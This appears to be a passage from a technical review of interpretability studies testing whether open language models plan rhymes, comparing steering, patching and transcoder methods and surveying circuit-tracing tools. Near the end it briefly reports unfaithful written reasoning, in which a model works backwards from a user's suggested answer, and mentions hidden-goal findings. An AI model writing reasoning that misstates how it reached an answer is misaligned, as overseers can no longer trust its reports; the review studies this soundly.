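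But the peak is at the final position, where the model is about to write the missing word, so a feature that promotes "around" can act there without any planning. Jacopin reported in a July 2026 correction that the same intervention has no effect at the line break in these models. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) later tested the same models and CLTs on 444 pairs of original and injected rhymes. At line breaks, the intervention raised the probability to at most 3.3 times the lowest value in the sweep for Llama and 1.4 times for Gemma, compared with several million times at the last position in Jacopin's example.

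The result agrees with Nainani and colleagues' conclusion about Gemma, but *Planning or Improvisation?* acknowledges a weakness in the method. The experimenters chose features by the words those features promote, which tends to select ones that act just before the model writes a word. Anthropic had used features that its graph showed were active on the line break. If Gemma or Llama had similar features, this search could have missed them.

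### Why Qwen and Gemma might differ from Haiku

Size is the most obvious explanation. Anthropic has not published Haiku's size, but Haiku is presumably larger than most of the models in these tests. Within the Qwen family, recall of "an", steered rhymes and "say X" features all improve with size, and forward planning develops before backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen think that a model learns backward planning late because it has to learn a separate way of preparing for each kind of word. It may do so only after it runs out of easier ways to improve its predictions.

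Other evidence suggests that size matters but is not the only factor. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that information about the coming rhyme is easier to read from the line break in larger models, though this doesn't show that the models use it. In *What's the plan?* (2026), a feature for words that rhyme with "night" is also active on the line break in Gemma 2 9B, but a similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B does not mark the line break in this way. The two models are almost the same size, so something else about their design or training must account for the difference.

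How a language model is trained could affect how much it plans. When a model learning from text fails to predict "an" before "accountant", it incurs a small loss on that one token, but the text then supplies the correct article and the model continues from there. It never has to finish a sentence it has started badly. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own outputs, so it does have to continue from its mistakes. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this may put more pressure on models to plan, but they did not test it.

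Hanna and Ameisen's comparison of base and instruction-tuned Qwen models doesn't settle the matter. The base models did slightly better at choosing "an", and the instruction-tuned ones did much better at choosing "is". They attribute these differences to the kinds of text each model was trained on. A proper test would be to train two copies of one model, only one of them with reinforcement learning on long outputs, and compare their couplets.

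The third possibility is that Qwen and Gemma plan, but the available SAEs and transcoders don't show it. Even Anthropic's CLT for Haiku may have missed some planned words, and the Qwen transcoders have gaps. In a small experiment with ten Chinese sentences, the models had to choose a measure word, such as "head" in "four head of cattle", before writing the noun. Features for the noun influenced this choice about twice as strongly when the rest of the model could respond as when the team froze it. Some of the intermediate steps must therefore happen in later MLP layers, but for many measure words the graphs contained no features for these steps.

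This explanation is plausible for Nainani and colleagues' result, because their program can test a plan only if it finds a feature for the planned word. It is less convincing for Qwen's couplets. Hanna and Ameisen intervened on the sound at the end of the first line and let the rest of the model respond freely. If Qwen had used that sound to choose a word before starting the second line, the intervention should have changed that word and the words leading up to it, whether or not any transcoder had a feature for the chosen word. Gaps in the transcoders could still have weakened the intervention by leaving part of the original sound in place.

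## Planning in rhymes: tests without transcoders (January to May 2026)

Two studies from 2026 work directly on the model's activations, so gaps in the transcoders don't affect them. In *What's the plan?* (January), Jim Maar, Denis Paperno, Callum McDougall and Neel Nanda conclude that language models with as few as 1 billion parameters plan their rhymes. In *Where's the Plan?* (May), Nicole Ma and Nick Rui of Stanford University report that only one of the 14 models they tested, Gemma 3 27B, uses rhyme information stored at the line break. Anthropic had located Haiku's plan at that same position.

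The two conclusions seem to contradict each other, and neither fully matches what the feature-circuit studies found. Most of the conflict comes from different definitions of planning, but some is about what the models do.

### Steering with average activations

Maar and colleagues worked with 10 rhyme families, sets of words that rhyme with each other, such as the "-ight" words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family, and the team used 85 of them to prepare the intervention and 20 to test it. The 23 models came from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families and had between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

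The intervention is a steering vector, a direction that the experimenter adds to a model's activations to push its output one way or another. To turn an "-ick" rhyme into an "-ain" rhyme, the team ran the model on first lines of both kinds and subtracted one average activation from the other:

$$s^{(\ell,i)}_{1\to 2} = m\left(\frac{1}{|P_2|}\sum_{p \in P_2} x_i^{(\ell)}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|P_1|}\sum_{p \in P_1} x_i^{(\ell)}(p)\right)$$

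Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two sets of 85 lines, $x_i^{(\ell)}(p)$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $i$ on line $p$, and $m$ is 1.5. As an invented example, suppose the "-ick" lines average 2 along some direction and the "-ain" lines average 6. The vector adds 1.5 × 4 = 6, which moves a typical "-ick" line from 2 to 8, past the "-ain" average. Maar and colleagues chose a multiplier above 1 because it gave more consistent results.

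They added the vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. For each model and pair of rhymes, they kept the layer and position with the largest effect, which makes the results look somewhat better than if the layer and position had been fixed in advance. The model then wrote the second line 50 times for each of the 20 test prompts.

When steered, most models ended the line in the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the original one. The clearest exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhyme badly even without steering. One prompt for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B was "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". The model usually continued with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards "-ain", it tended to follow "enduring" with "sun and rain".

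Steering towards a particular word was much less successful. After a first line ending in "tight", the team tried to steer the models towards either "light" or "night", but this changed the word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. Using a different method, Hanna and Ameisen had also found that Qwen mostly represents a sound rather than a chosen word. Haiku's features for "rabbit" and "habit" were more specific.

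### Regenerating the last word

A steered rhyme is evidence of forward planning at most. To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues checked whether the rest of the second line leads up to the rhyme:

1. The model writes a second line as usual, for example "And stood for years, enduring every trick".
2. The team deletes the first line, so that nothing in the prompt calls for a rhyme, and also deletes "trick".
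3. The model completes "And stood for years, enduring every".
4. The team counts how often the new last word belongs to the "-ick" family.

If the model had written the line without regard to the rhyme, "-ick" words should come back only at the rate expected by chance. The team estimated that rate from how often words from the other rhyme families appeared. All the models exceeded it. Lines written under steering also led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. In the example, "And stood for years, enduring sun and" leads naturally to "rain".

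This is broader evidence of backward planning than the few examples Anthropic gave for Haiku, but it doesn't show how early the preparation starts. In "sun and rain", the words "sun and" provide nearly all the setup for "rain", so a model could write most of the line freely and prepare for the rhyme only near the end.

The vector itself may also be confounded. Many "-ight" words have to do with light and darkness, so an average over lines ending in them may carry that theme along with the sound. A model pushed towards the theme might write "bathed in golden" and later complete it with "light" without having planned a rhyme. Maar and colleagues replaced training sets in which one word was too common, which should reduce the problem but can't remove a theme that the whole rhyme family shares.

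The team found similar effects in question answering, where the theme matters less. They steered models between answers such as "an eye" and "a heart", and the article shifted to match the new noun in all 23 models. They also tried a task modelled on Hanna and Ameisen's. Given a prompt in which there were seven keys and four were lost, Gemma 3 27B normally wrote that there "are 3". Steering at the question mark made it write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. The model never wrote "1" when the team put "is" into the prompt without steering, so the vector must have carried something about the number as well as the verb. Steering seldom changed the number on the other prompts in the set.

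### Two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B

To see how the plan reaches the second line, Maar and colleagues looked at four couplets in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They steered at the line break in layer 27 and picked a point in the second line where this strongly changed the model's predictions. Then they turned the steering off and replaced the output of just two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, with what those heads had produced under steering. In the table, a positive number means that the model prefers the steered ending:

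| First line ends in | Usual ending | Steered ending | No steering | Full steering | Two heads replaced | Effect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brick | every trick | sun and rain | −2.60 | 5.48 | 4.61 | 89% |
| pain | in vain | quite sick | −3.37 | 4.77 | 1.47 | 59% |
| wing | where true joy will sing | bathed in golden light | −14.50 | 3.39 | 2.06 | 93% |
| height | day and the night | the ages they sing | −4.94 | 0.93 | −1.07 | 66% |

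Each number is the difference between the logits of the two endings' first tokens. For the brick couplet, full steering moves the difference by 5.48 + 2.60 = 8.08, and the two heads move it by 4.61 + 2.60 = 7.21, or 89% as much. In the last couplet, the heads also recover most of the effect, but not enough to change the model's preference.

Throughout the second line, both heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break. Their output matters only at certain points, usually towards the end of that line, and later MLP layers turn it into predictions of particular words. Hanna and Ameisen traced a similar route in Qwen, where heads also carry the rhyme from the end of the first line. Four chosen couplets can't show how general the two heads' role is, but they show that a model can pass a rhyme along through very few components.

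### Can outsiders reproduce the Haiku result?

Maar and colleagues say that the Haiku findings "cannot be independently reproduced" because the model is closed and the method is so complex. They are right about the closed model, and no work on open models changes that. Complexity was already a less compelling reason by January 2026, because the circuit-tracer library and its transcoders were public, and Hanna and Ameisen used them to study rhymes in Qwen. Complexity is still an obstacle for models without transcoders, including several of the 23 that Maar and colleagues tested.

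The simpler approach is cheap. On Manifund, a website where donors fund small projects, Maar put the compute cost of all the experiments at $600 to $800. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one large CLT for Gemma 2 9B would take thousands of GPU-hours to train.

The team overlaps with the original one, because McDougall also co-wrote both Anthropic papers. But the method shares almost nothing with circuit tracing. It has no features to label and no graph, so a researcher who expects to find a plan has less room to read one into the results.

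### Reading a rhyme and using it

Ma and Rui asked separately whether a model's activations contain information about the coming rhyme and whether the model uses it. They tested Qwen 3 from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, Gemma 3 from 1 to 27 billion, and Llama 3 from 1 to 70 billion.

For the first question, they trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word from the activations at one position. In ordinary text, a probe looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. At the line break of a couplet, where the rhyme is also about eight tokens away, probes on the largest models did far better. In Gemma 3, probes at the line break beat probes at the next position by a margin that grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In the smaller Qwen and Llama models, the margin was indistinguishable from zero.

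For the second question, they used activation patching. They took pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They ran the "fright" prompt with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the "fear" prompt, and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". One successful patch on the last word produced "and hoped that someone would appear". With five prompt pairs and 20 samples for each, these were the rates when they replaced the activations of all layers at one position:

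| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes can read information about the rhyme at the line break in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3 70B, yet replacing that information has almost no effect. Ma and Rui suggest that it may simply accumulate there because the line break attends to the word before it. Hanna and Ameisen had warned that probes can find information that has little effect on a model's output. In their own experiment, they probed models for the animal that would appear in the next sentence of a story. The probes did well on some models, but patching in activations from another story at the probed position produced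 that story's animal less than 10% of the time.

### The handoff in Gemma 3 27B

When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time in Gemma 3 27B, they saw the rhyme information move from the last word to the line break. Patching the last word worked well in the early layers but lost its effect around layer 30, about where patching the line break began to work. The line-break effect peaked at layer 33, where 63% of the second lines took the new rhyme. The 95% interval is wide, from 48% to 78%, because there were only five prompt pairs and their individual rates ranged from 40% to 90%. Even the low end is far above the rate for any other model at the line break.

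They cross-checked the result with steering vectors computed from 1,000 prompts, using much the same method as Maar and colleagues. Steering at the line break produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma 3 27B and had no visible effect in the largest Qwen and Llama models. The handoff is therefore unlikely to be specific to the five prompts.

Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word. Replacing the outputs of the top one, two or three heads did almost nothing, but replacing the top five gave the new rhyme in 46% of samples. In a stricter version, they changed only what the heads read from the last word. The same five heads then gave the new rhyme in 57% of samples, about 90% of the 63% achieved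 by replacing the entire activation at the best layer. The 90% estimate is rough because it comes from the same five prompt pairs. Randomly chosen heads never gave the new rhyme, and adding more heads to the five reduced the effect.

These five heads write the rhyme into the line break, whereas the two in Gemma 2 9B read it from the end of the first line while the model is generating the second. Nobody has yet traced both steps in one model.

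Gemma 3 27B can also rhyme using either the line break or the last word before it. Maar and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the line break, to the last word, or to both. The model could still rhyme with either one blocked, but it no longer rhymed well with both blocked. This may explain why patching the line break left a third of the lines unchanged, since the model could still get the original rhyme from the last word.

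Ma and Rui wrongly say in their introduction that researchers had applied transcoder circuits "only to closed-source models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku". Dunefsky and colleagues had traced transcoder circuits in GPT-2 in 2024, the circuit-tracer team had published graphs of Gemma and Llama in May 2025, and Ma and Rui's own references include Hanna and Ameisen's study of Qwen. The mistake doesn't affect their experiments, but it makes patching look like the only way to study these models. They are right that training transcoders takes a great deal of computing.

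### How the four studies compare

| Study | Models | Method | What counts as planning | Position tested | Verdict on rhymes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Suppressing SAE features | A feature for a later word, whose removal changes the next word, the words between and the later word | Every token before the rhyme | Improvises (one couplet) |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen 3, 0.6B to 14B | Changing transcoder features | A representation that causes the later word and also wording that prepares for it | End of the first line | Larger models plan forward but not clearly backward |
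| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Steering with average activations | A representation that causes the rhyme and also wording that makes it more likely | Last word or line break, whichever works better | All plan, larger ones more strongly |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Probes and activation patching | An activation whose replacement redirects the rhyme | Last word and line break | Only Gemma 3 27B has a planning site at the line break |

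### Conflicts over definitions

The largest disagreement is about whether the last word of the first line can hold a plan. Maar and colleagues found that steering works there in every model and count this as forward planning. Ma and Rui found much the same effect in all except the smallest models, but they say these models rely on the rhyme word throughout and have no planning site at the line break. The last word would qualify as a planning site under a literal reading of Ma and Rui's own definition.

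The reluctance to call this a plan is reasonable. A model could write its second line without using the rhyme until the final word, and only then look back to see what that word must rhyme with. Changing "brick" to something like "rain" in its activations would still change its rhyme, just as editing the prompt would, so an effect at "brick" is compatible with improvisation. An effect at the line break is harder to explain this way, because the line break has no sound of its own and the model must have copied the rhyme there. Even so, Gemma 3 27B may only have moved the required sound to a more convenient position, without yet choosing a word.

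The same objection applies to Hanna and Ameisen's evidence for forward planning in Qwen, since they also intervened at the end of the first line. Unlike a stored requirement, a plan shapes the words leading up to the rhyme, and the two tests of backward planning differ on this point.

In the brick couplet, Maar and colleagues test whether "enduring sun and" leads to an "-ain" word when the first line is removed. Hanna and Ameisen's test would keep the first line and the steering, and compare "enduring sun and" with the original "enduring every". But a model that still has access to the rhyme may produce a suitable word after almost any phrase, so this test can miss a modest amount of preparation. Maar and colleagues' test can detect a modest amount, but it also counts preparation that starts one or two words before the end. A model that plans over a short phrase could therefore pass one test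 and fail the other.

Ma and Rui did not test backward planning. Their prompts already include the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the patch could not affect how the line begins. Their result locates the information that determines the rhyme, but it gives little evidence about how far ahead Gemma 3 27B prepares for it.

### Conflicts over facts

Apart from differences in definitions, the studies largely agree about Qwen. All three that include it found that the end of the first line determines the rhyme in the larger models, and the two that tested the line break separately found that it has little effect. It is still unclear how much the upcoming rhyme affects the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen saw no strong effect, although the small differences in the 8B and 14B models were in the direction that backward planning would predict. Maar and colleagues found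 a measurable effect. Running both tests on the same Qwen couplets would show whether the difference comes from the tests or from the prompts.

Nainani and colleagues concluded that Gemma 2 2B improvises, but they relied on a single couplet and on SAE features that might have missed a plan. *Planning or Improvisation?* later tested the line break in this model without using features. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, and replaced the line break's activations at every layer with those from the other poem. Only 11 of 1,260 fourth lines took the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without the patch. About 30% kept the original rhyme, which was similar to the rate without the patch. The activations at the two line breaks differed slightly, so some trace of the rhyme word was present, but the model did not use it to choose the rhyme.

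This is strong evidence that Gemma 2 2B keeps no usable plan at the line break, and it agrees with Ma and Rui's results for the smaller Gemma 3 models. It doesn't contradict Maar and colleagues, whose claim about small models depends on steering the last word. Their Manifund page also listed Gemma 2 only at 9 and 27 billion parameters among the models they planned to study.

An earlier result is harder to reconcile with theirs. In April, Jacopin reported that six methods without transcoders, including steering vectors and activation patching, all failed to redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B. Steering succeeded less than 0.5% of the time for each of 20 rhyme groups, whereas Ma and Rui redirected 37% of the rhymes in the smaller Gemma 3 1B by patching the last word. Jacopin first took the failures as a sign that only transcoders could reveal planning, then in July limited the conclusion to the six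 methods tested. Such methods can fail because of the position or strength chosen, so the failures are weak evidence that Gemma 2 2B is different.

Jacopin later reran Maar and colleagues' steering on three small models. The steering reduced the share of rhyming lines from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B but raised it by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B at a slightly lower strength. Jacopin points out that the same multiplier can push models by very different amounts, because the vector was about ten times longer in Gemma 2 2B than in Llama 3.2 3B. Part of that difference in length may only reflect larger activations in Gemma. However, the effects were still opposite when Jacopin matched the strength of the push. A direct test would be to patch the last word of the first line in Gemma 2 2B and then apply the regeneration test to the lines the model writes.

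Two of the tested models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, use the line break as Haiku does. Ma and Rui found this only in Gemma 3 27B, but they didn't test Gemma 2. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break also works well in Gemma 2 9B. In that model, they changed the rhyme in 832 of 1,000 samples using two features from Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, so sparse features can sometimes capture this kind of information. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the line break matters in Gemma 2 9B but not in the larger Gemma 3 12B or Llama 3 70B. Both models that use the line break come from Google, and none of the studies has identified what in their design or training makes the difference.

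## Larger open models, attention and the results not yet tested (2026)

The early replications could not include Gemma 3 27B, the only model in which Ma and Rui found a usable rhyme at the line break, because it had no public transcoders. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a collection of SAEs, transcoders and related networks for the Gemma 3 family. This increased the size of the largest model that outsiders could trace from 14 to 27 billion parameters.

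Wider coverage has not yet led to many more replications of the Haiku results. Work on open models has concentrated on facts, languages, arithmetic and rhymes. The findings on refusals, invented facts, unfaithful reasoning and hidden goals remain largely untested outside Anthropic.

### Models with public transcoders

These sets work with the circuit-tracer library or with Neuronpedia's graph explorer:

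| Model | Type | Trained by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | per-layer | Google DeepMind |
| Gemma 2, 2B | cross-layer, two sizes | the library's team |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | per-layer, and some cross-layer | Google DeepMind |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | per-layer and cross-layer | the library's team |
| Llama 3.1, 8B Instruct | per-layer | Zhao and colleagues |
| Qwen 3, 0.6B to 14B | per-layer | the library's team |
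| Qwen 3, 0.6B and 1.7B | cross-layer | BluelightAI |
| Qwen 3, 1.7B | transcoders plus sparse attention | OpenMOSS |
| GPT-OSS, 20B | cross-layer | probably the library's team |

Hanna and colleagues don't say who trained the transcoder set for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, but it is hosted under the same online account as their own sets. The latest listed release of their library, version 0.5.0 from 18 April 2026, added support for TopK transcoders, which made those from the Meta study usable. The library's model list includes no transcoders for newer open models such as Gemma 4 or Qwen 3.6.

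Public transcoders are not always good. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports that the library team's transcoders for Qwen 3 have 163,840 features per layer at every model size. The residual stream grows from 1,024 dimensions in the smallest of these models to 5,120 in the 14B model, so the number of features per dimension falls from 160 to 32. Shabalin and Piotrowski call the transcoders they tested for Qwen 3 4B "weak". If those are the public ones that Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-4B* page credits to Hanna and Piotrowski, one of the critics helped make them. The criticism lends some support to the suspicion that the studies of Qwen's rhymes missed features.

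The larger the Gemma 3 model, the more its transcoder resembles the MLP it replaces. In the late layers, features that copy single neurons account for 57.9% of all feature activity in the 1B model and 82.8% in the 27B model. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the growing share of such features to larger models having more neurons while the transcoders stay the same width. Someone who traces Gemma 3 27B will therefore mostly see features that copy single neurons in the last part of the graph.

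### Any model and any direction

The first versions of circuit-tracer worked only with models rewritten for the TransformerLens library. In January 2026, Hanna and colleagues added support for NNSight, which works on a model's original code. The user supplies a short file specifying where the required parts are in the model. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that users could now generate graphs for "any model". The software allows this, but users still need a transcoder for every MLP layer, and most models have none.

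The change made Gemma 3 traceable, with some limitations. At first, users could compute graphs for all sizes but display them only for the 270M model and some versions of the 1B model, because the text examples for the other models' features were not ready. Prompts for the instruction-tuned models must open with the standard markers of a user's turn. Google DeepMind did not train the transcoders on those first few positions, so the library has to leave them out of the error calculation. To trace the Dallas sentence in these models, users therefore have to format it as a message to an assistant.

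Before version 0.4.0, released in February, a graph could only explain one or more of the most likely next tokens. It can now explain any token the user names, or any direction in the model's activations. In the formula for an edge, the chosen direction replaces the target feature's encoder $W_{enc,\,t}$.

This matters for behaviours that don't come down to one word. A model can refuse a request in hundreds of ways, and a graph for the first token, which might be "I", would mostly explain why the response starts with that word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest finding a direction for the behaviour and tracing back from that. One way is to subtract the average activations on prompts the model answers from the average on prompts it refuses. The resulting graph shows which features push the model towards refusing, but it can't show that the direction controls refusal. Testing that requires a separate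 intervention.

Shabalin and Piotrowski have tried something of this kind on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B. They took an existing method of making a model express distress, in which a user sets impossible arithmetic puzzles and firmly rejects the answers for three turns, and condensed it into one short prompt. They then built a graph around a steering vector for distress, using neurons in place of transcoder features. The graph contains neurons for distress and apology. However, the researchers had Claude Haiku select the candidate neurons that fit those two descriptions, so their presence is a poor guide to how much of the behaviour they explain.

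### Training new transcoders with CLT-Forge

A group that wants to trace an unlisted model has to train its own transcoders, and CLT-Forge is meant to make it easier to train cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Its main demonstration is a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers. This CLT has about 18 billion decoder parameters, roughly fifteen times the model's total parameter count. Draye and colleagues trained it on 300 million tokens in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 136 GPU-hours.

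Much of the saving comes from skipping inactive features. The usual calculation multiplies every feature by its output vectors, including the great majority whose activation is zero. CLT-Forge looks up only the vectors of the active features and adds them together. For a CLT of this width, the lookup becomes faster once fewer than about 100 features are active per token, which happened a third of the way through the Llama run. The library switches to the lookup automatically at that point.

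CLT-Forge can save the model's activations to disk once and reuse them, whereas EleutherAI's library recomputes them during training. Saving them is useful if the training goes over the same text several times. Draye and colleagues report that storing each number in 8 bits and compressing the files cut the space for the Llama run from about 20 terabytes to about 4. Elsewhere they give the largest reduction as 3.6 times, which would leave 5.6 terabytes, so one of the figures is wrong. The 8-bit format also introduces an error of 12.5% into the activations that the CLT learns from, which is not small compared with the 20% to 30% of the variance that the CLT already leaves unexplained.

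The finished CLTs have replacement scores of about 0.8, similar to those of earlier CLTs. Draye and colleagues also tried to train directly for a higher replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy. Replacement score therefore doesn't seem to be the better training target hoped for in the joint report of August 2025.

Despite its savings, CLT-Forge has so far reported results on a model of 1 billion parameters. It lists CLTs for larger models as future work.

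### Neurons where there are no transcoders

Researchers can also trace circuits without transcoders, as Arora and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 8B. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two approaches on Gemma 3 4B. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer, which on its own ruined the model's predictions. After they trained one linear map per layer to correct the output, the pruned model matched the original's predictions better than a model with transcoders did, but it reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately. They conclude that part of what transcoders learn does not affect the model's predictions.

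Neurons did less well in the graphs themselves. With 10 to 100 active units per token, neuron graphs had lower replacement scores than graphs from the Gemma Scope transcoders, though not lower than graphs from TopK transcoders. Specific concepts also often lack a neuron of their own. In the test with 1,500 word pairs, hardly any pair had one in the ordinary models, but 20.1% did in Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has many alternative MLPs per layer and uses only a few of them on each token, so it has far more neurons. Many of the newest open models have this design, so neurons may be more useful on them.

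Goodfire, which trained CLTs for GPT-2 in 2025, has also begun studying neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse, can be described concisely, and fire predictably enough to serve as units of explanation. Curt Tigges earlier helped build the graph explorer for transcoders.

### Why the model looked there

Because an attribution graph holds attention fixed, it can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. For some prompts, that is the only interesting part. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the original graph accounts for this with a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) criticize their own earlier method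 because this edge doesn't explain why the model copied that word and not another.

Their remedy, published by Anthropic on 31 July 2025, starts from the score that an attention head gives to each earlier position. Let $x_q$ be the residual stream at the position that is attending and $x_k$ the residual stream at the position it might attend to. The score is a product of the two, and if SAEs have split each of them into features, the product splits as well:

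$$\text{score} = x_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \left(v_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of features at the two positions, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions, and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. Each term pairs a feature at the attending position with a feature at the other position, so a researcher can sort the pairs by size to see which ones led the head to attend there.

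With invented numbers, suppose that a feature for "a name comes next" has activation 2 on the second "Aunt". On "Sally", a feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" has activation 3 and a general "first name" feature has activation 1. If the two pairs have weights of 0.5 and 0.4, the score is

$$2 \times 3 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 1 \times 0.4 = 3.8$$

The head converts scores into attention by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. If the only other position has a score of 2, "Sally" receives $e^{3.8}/(e^{3.8}+e^{2})$, or 86% of the attention. Without the aunt feature, its score falls to 0.8 and its share to 23%. That share depends as much on the other position's score as on Sally's. The method's main weakness is that it explains each score separately and does not automatically identify why the other positions received less attention.

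Kamath and colleagues also had to identify which heads carry an edge. Information can travel between two features several layers apart through any chain of heads, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the distance. They therefore put SAE features at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. The drawback is that the steps through the MLPs are no longer linear, and the explanation may hold only very close to the prompt being studied.

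In Haiku, the heads that copy "Sally" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the team removed the aunt feature from these heads' input, Haiku suggested other aunts' names. They had to do this to between 3% and 10% of all heads, because others compensated when only a few were changed. The method also explained how Haiku turns "small" into "large" when asked for the opposite of "petit", which its graph in March had not shown. The heads responsible respond to features for "opposite", and suppressing those features made Haiku offer French synonyms of "small" instead.

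All of this was again done on a closed model, and nobody had reproduced it on an open one when the joint report appeared in August 2025. The closest work came in April 2026 from OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, which used a different method. It builds on *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, in which He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace each attention layer with thousands of small artificial heads, called Lorsa heads. Only a few are active at a time, and each writes along a single direction. The idea is that real heads, like neurons, mix several jobs, and that the small ones can separate them. In the ICLR 2026 conference version, they report cleaner forms of several known kinds of head, including induction heads, which do the sort of copying seen with Aunt Sally, and successor heads, which turn an item into the next one in a sequence.

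OpenMOSS combined Lorsa with transcoders for Qwen 3 1.7B, so that both the attention and the MLP in every layer have a readable substitute. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that visitors to Neuronpedia could generate the resulting graphs. Lorsa heads appear as triangles and transcoder features as circles. Clicking a triangle shows the pairs of features that made the head attend from one position to another (Neuronpedia, *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*).

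This gives outsiders the kind of information that Kamath and colleagues had for Haiku, but it doesn't replicate their experiments. Kamath and colleagues explained the model's own attention heads. They had also tried replacing attention layers with substitutes, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. Lorsa is a substitute of this kind, so the size of its errors matters a good deal. Lin and colleagues show a new Dallas graph that includes attention, but they report neither a replacement score nor any interventions. The Aunt Sally prompt would be a natural test, since even a small model can copy a name.

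*Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026), the work of a single researcher, attempts a full replacement of GPT-2. It uses separate transcoders for attention queries, keys and values, in addition to the usual ones for MLPs. About 10 to 20 features per token are enough for the queries, and the same number for the keys.

### The case studies without an open counterpart

Hanna and Ameisen explain why so many of Haiku's behaviours remain unstudied on open models. Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters perform poorly on the more complex tasks, so there is often no behaviour to trace, and more capable models have lacked transcoders. The computing resources required are also an obstacle, though a smaller one than it may seem. Their study, which they call the largest of its kind on open models, takes about one day on a single H200 chip and 3 terabytes of disk space.

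The explanation works well for unfaithful written reasoning, the example they give. A model can work backwards from a user's suggested answer, as Haiku did, only if it can do the arithmetic in reverse. Hanna and Ameisen think the tracing itself would be straightforward, because there is a single answer token to trace back from. Zhao and colleagues came closest with their graphs of reasoning steps in Llama 3.1 8B, but they used them to predict whether a step was wrong. Detecting errors is different from detecting unfaithfulness, because a model can faithfully write down mistaken reasoning, or reach a correct answer by a route other than the one it writes down.

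That explanation works less well for known and unknown names. A model doesn't need to be very capable to have a default "can't answer" response that familiar names switch off, as Haiku does. It only needs assistant training, and small assistants both decline questions and make up facts about unfamiliar people. Gemma Scope 2 provides transcoders for instruction-tuned models from 270 million parameters upwards, but nobody appears to have published an experiment that asks one of these models which sport Michael Batkin plays and looks for the same default.

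The situation is similar for refusals. Google DeepMind built the demonstration for Gemma Scope 2 around safety-relevant features in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B, and Neuronpedia added circuit tracing for the new transcoders. Researchers could use these tools to study refusal, but this work does not yet test Anthropic's claim that a general "harmful request" feature collects input from many specific ones.

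A graph with frozen attention would be unreliable for that test. In November 2025, Anthropic described an experiment with 129 multiple-choice questions that Haiku answers perfectly. When the user first announced a harmful purpose, accuracy dropped to 48.1%, about what guessing between two options would give. The researchers found that features for harm, together with a refusal feature, reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. An ordinary attribution graph treats attention as fixed, so it would not show why attention to the correct answer fell. If refusals in Gemma work similarly, finding the cause would require a method like Lorsa or query-key tracing.

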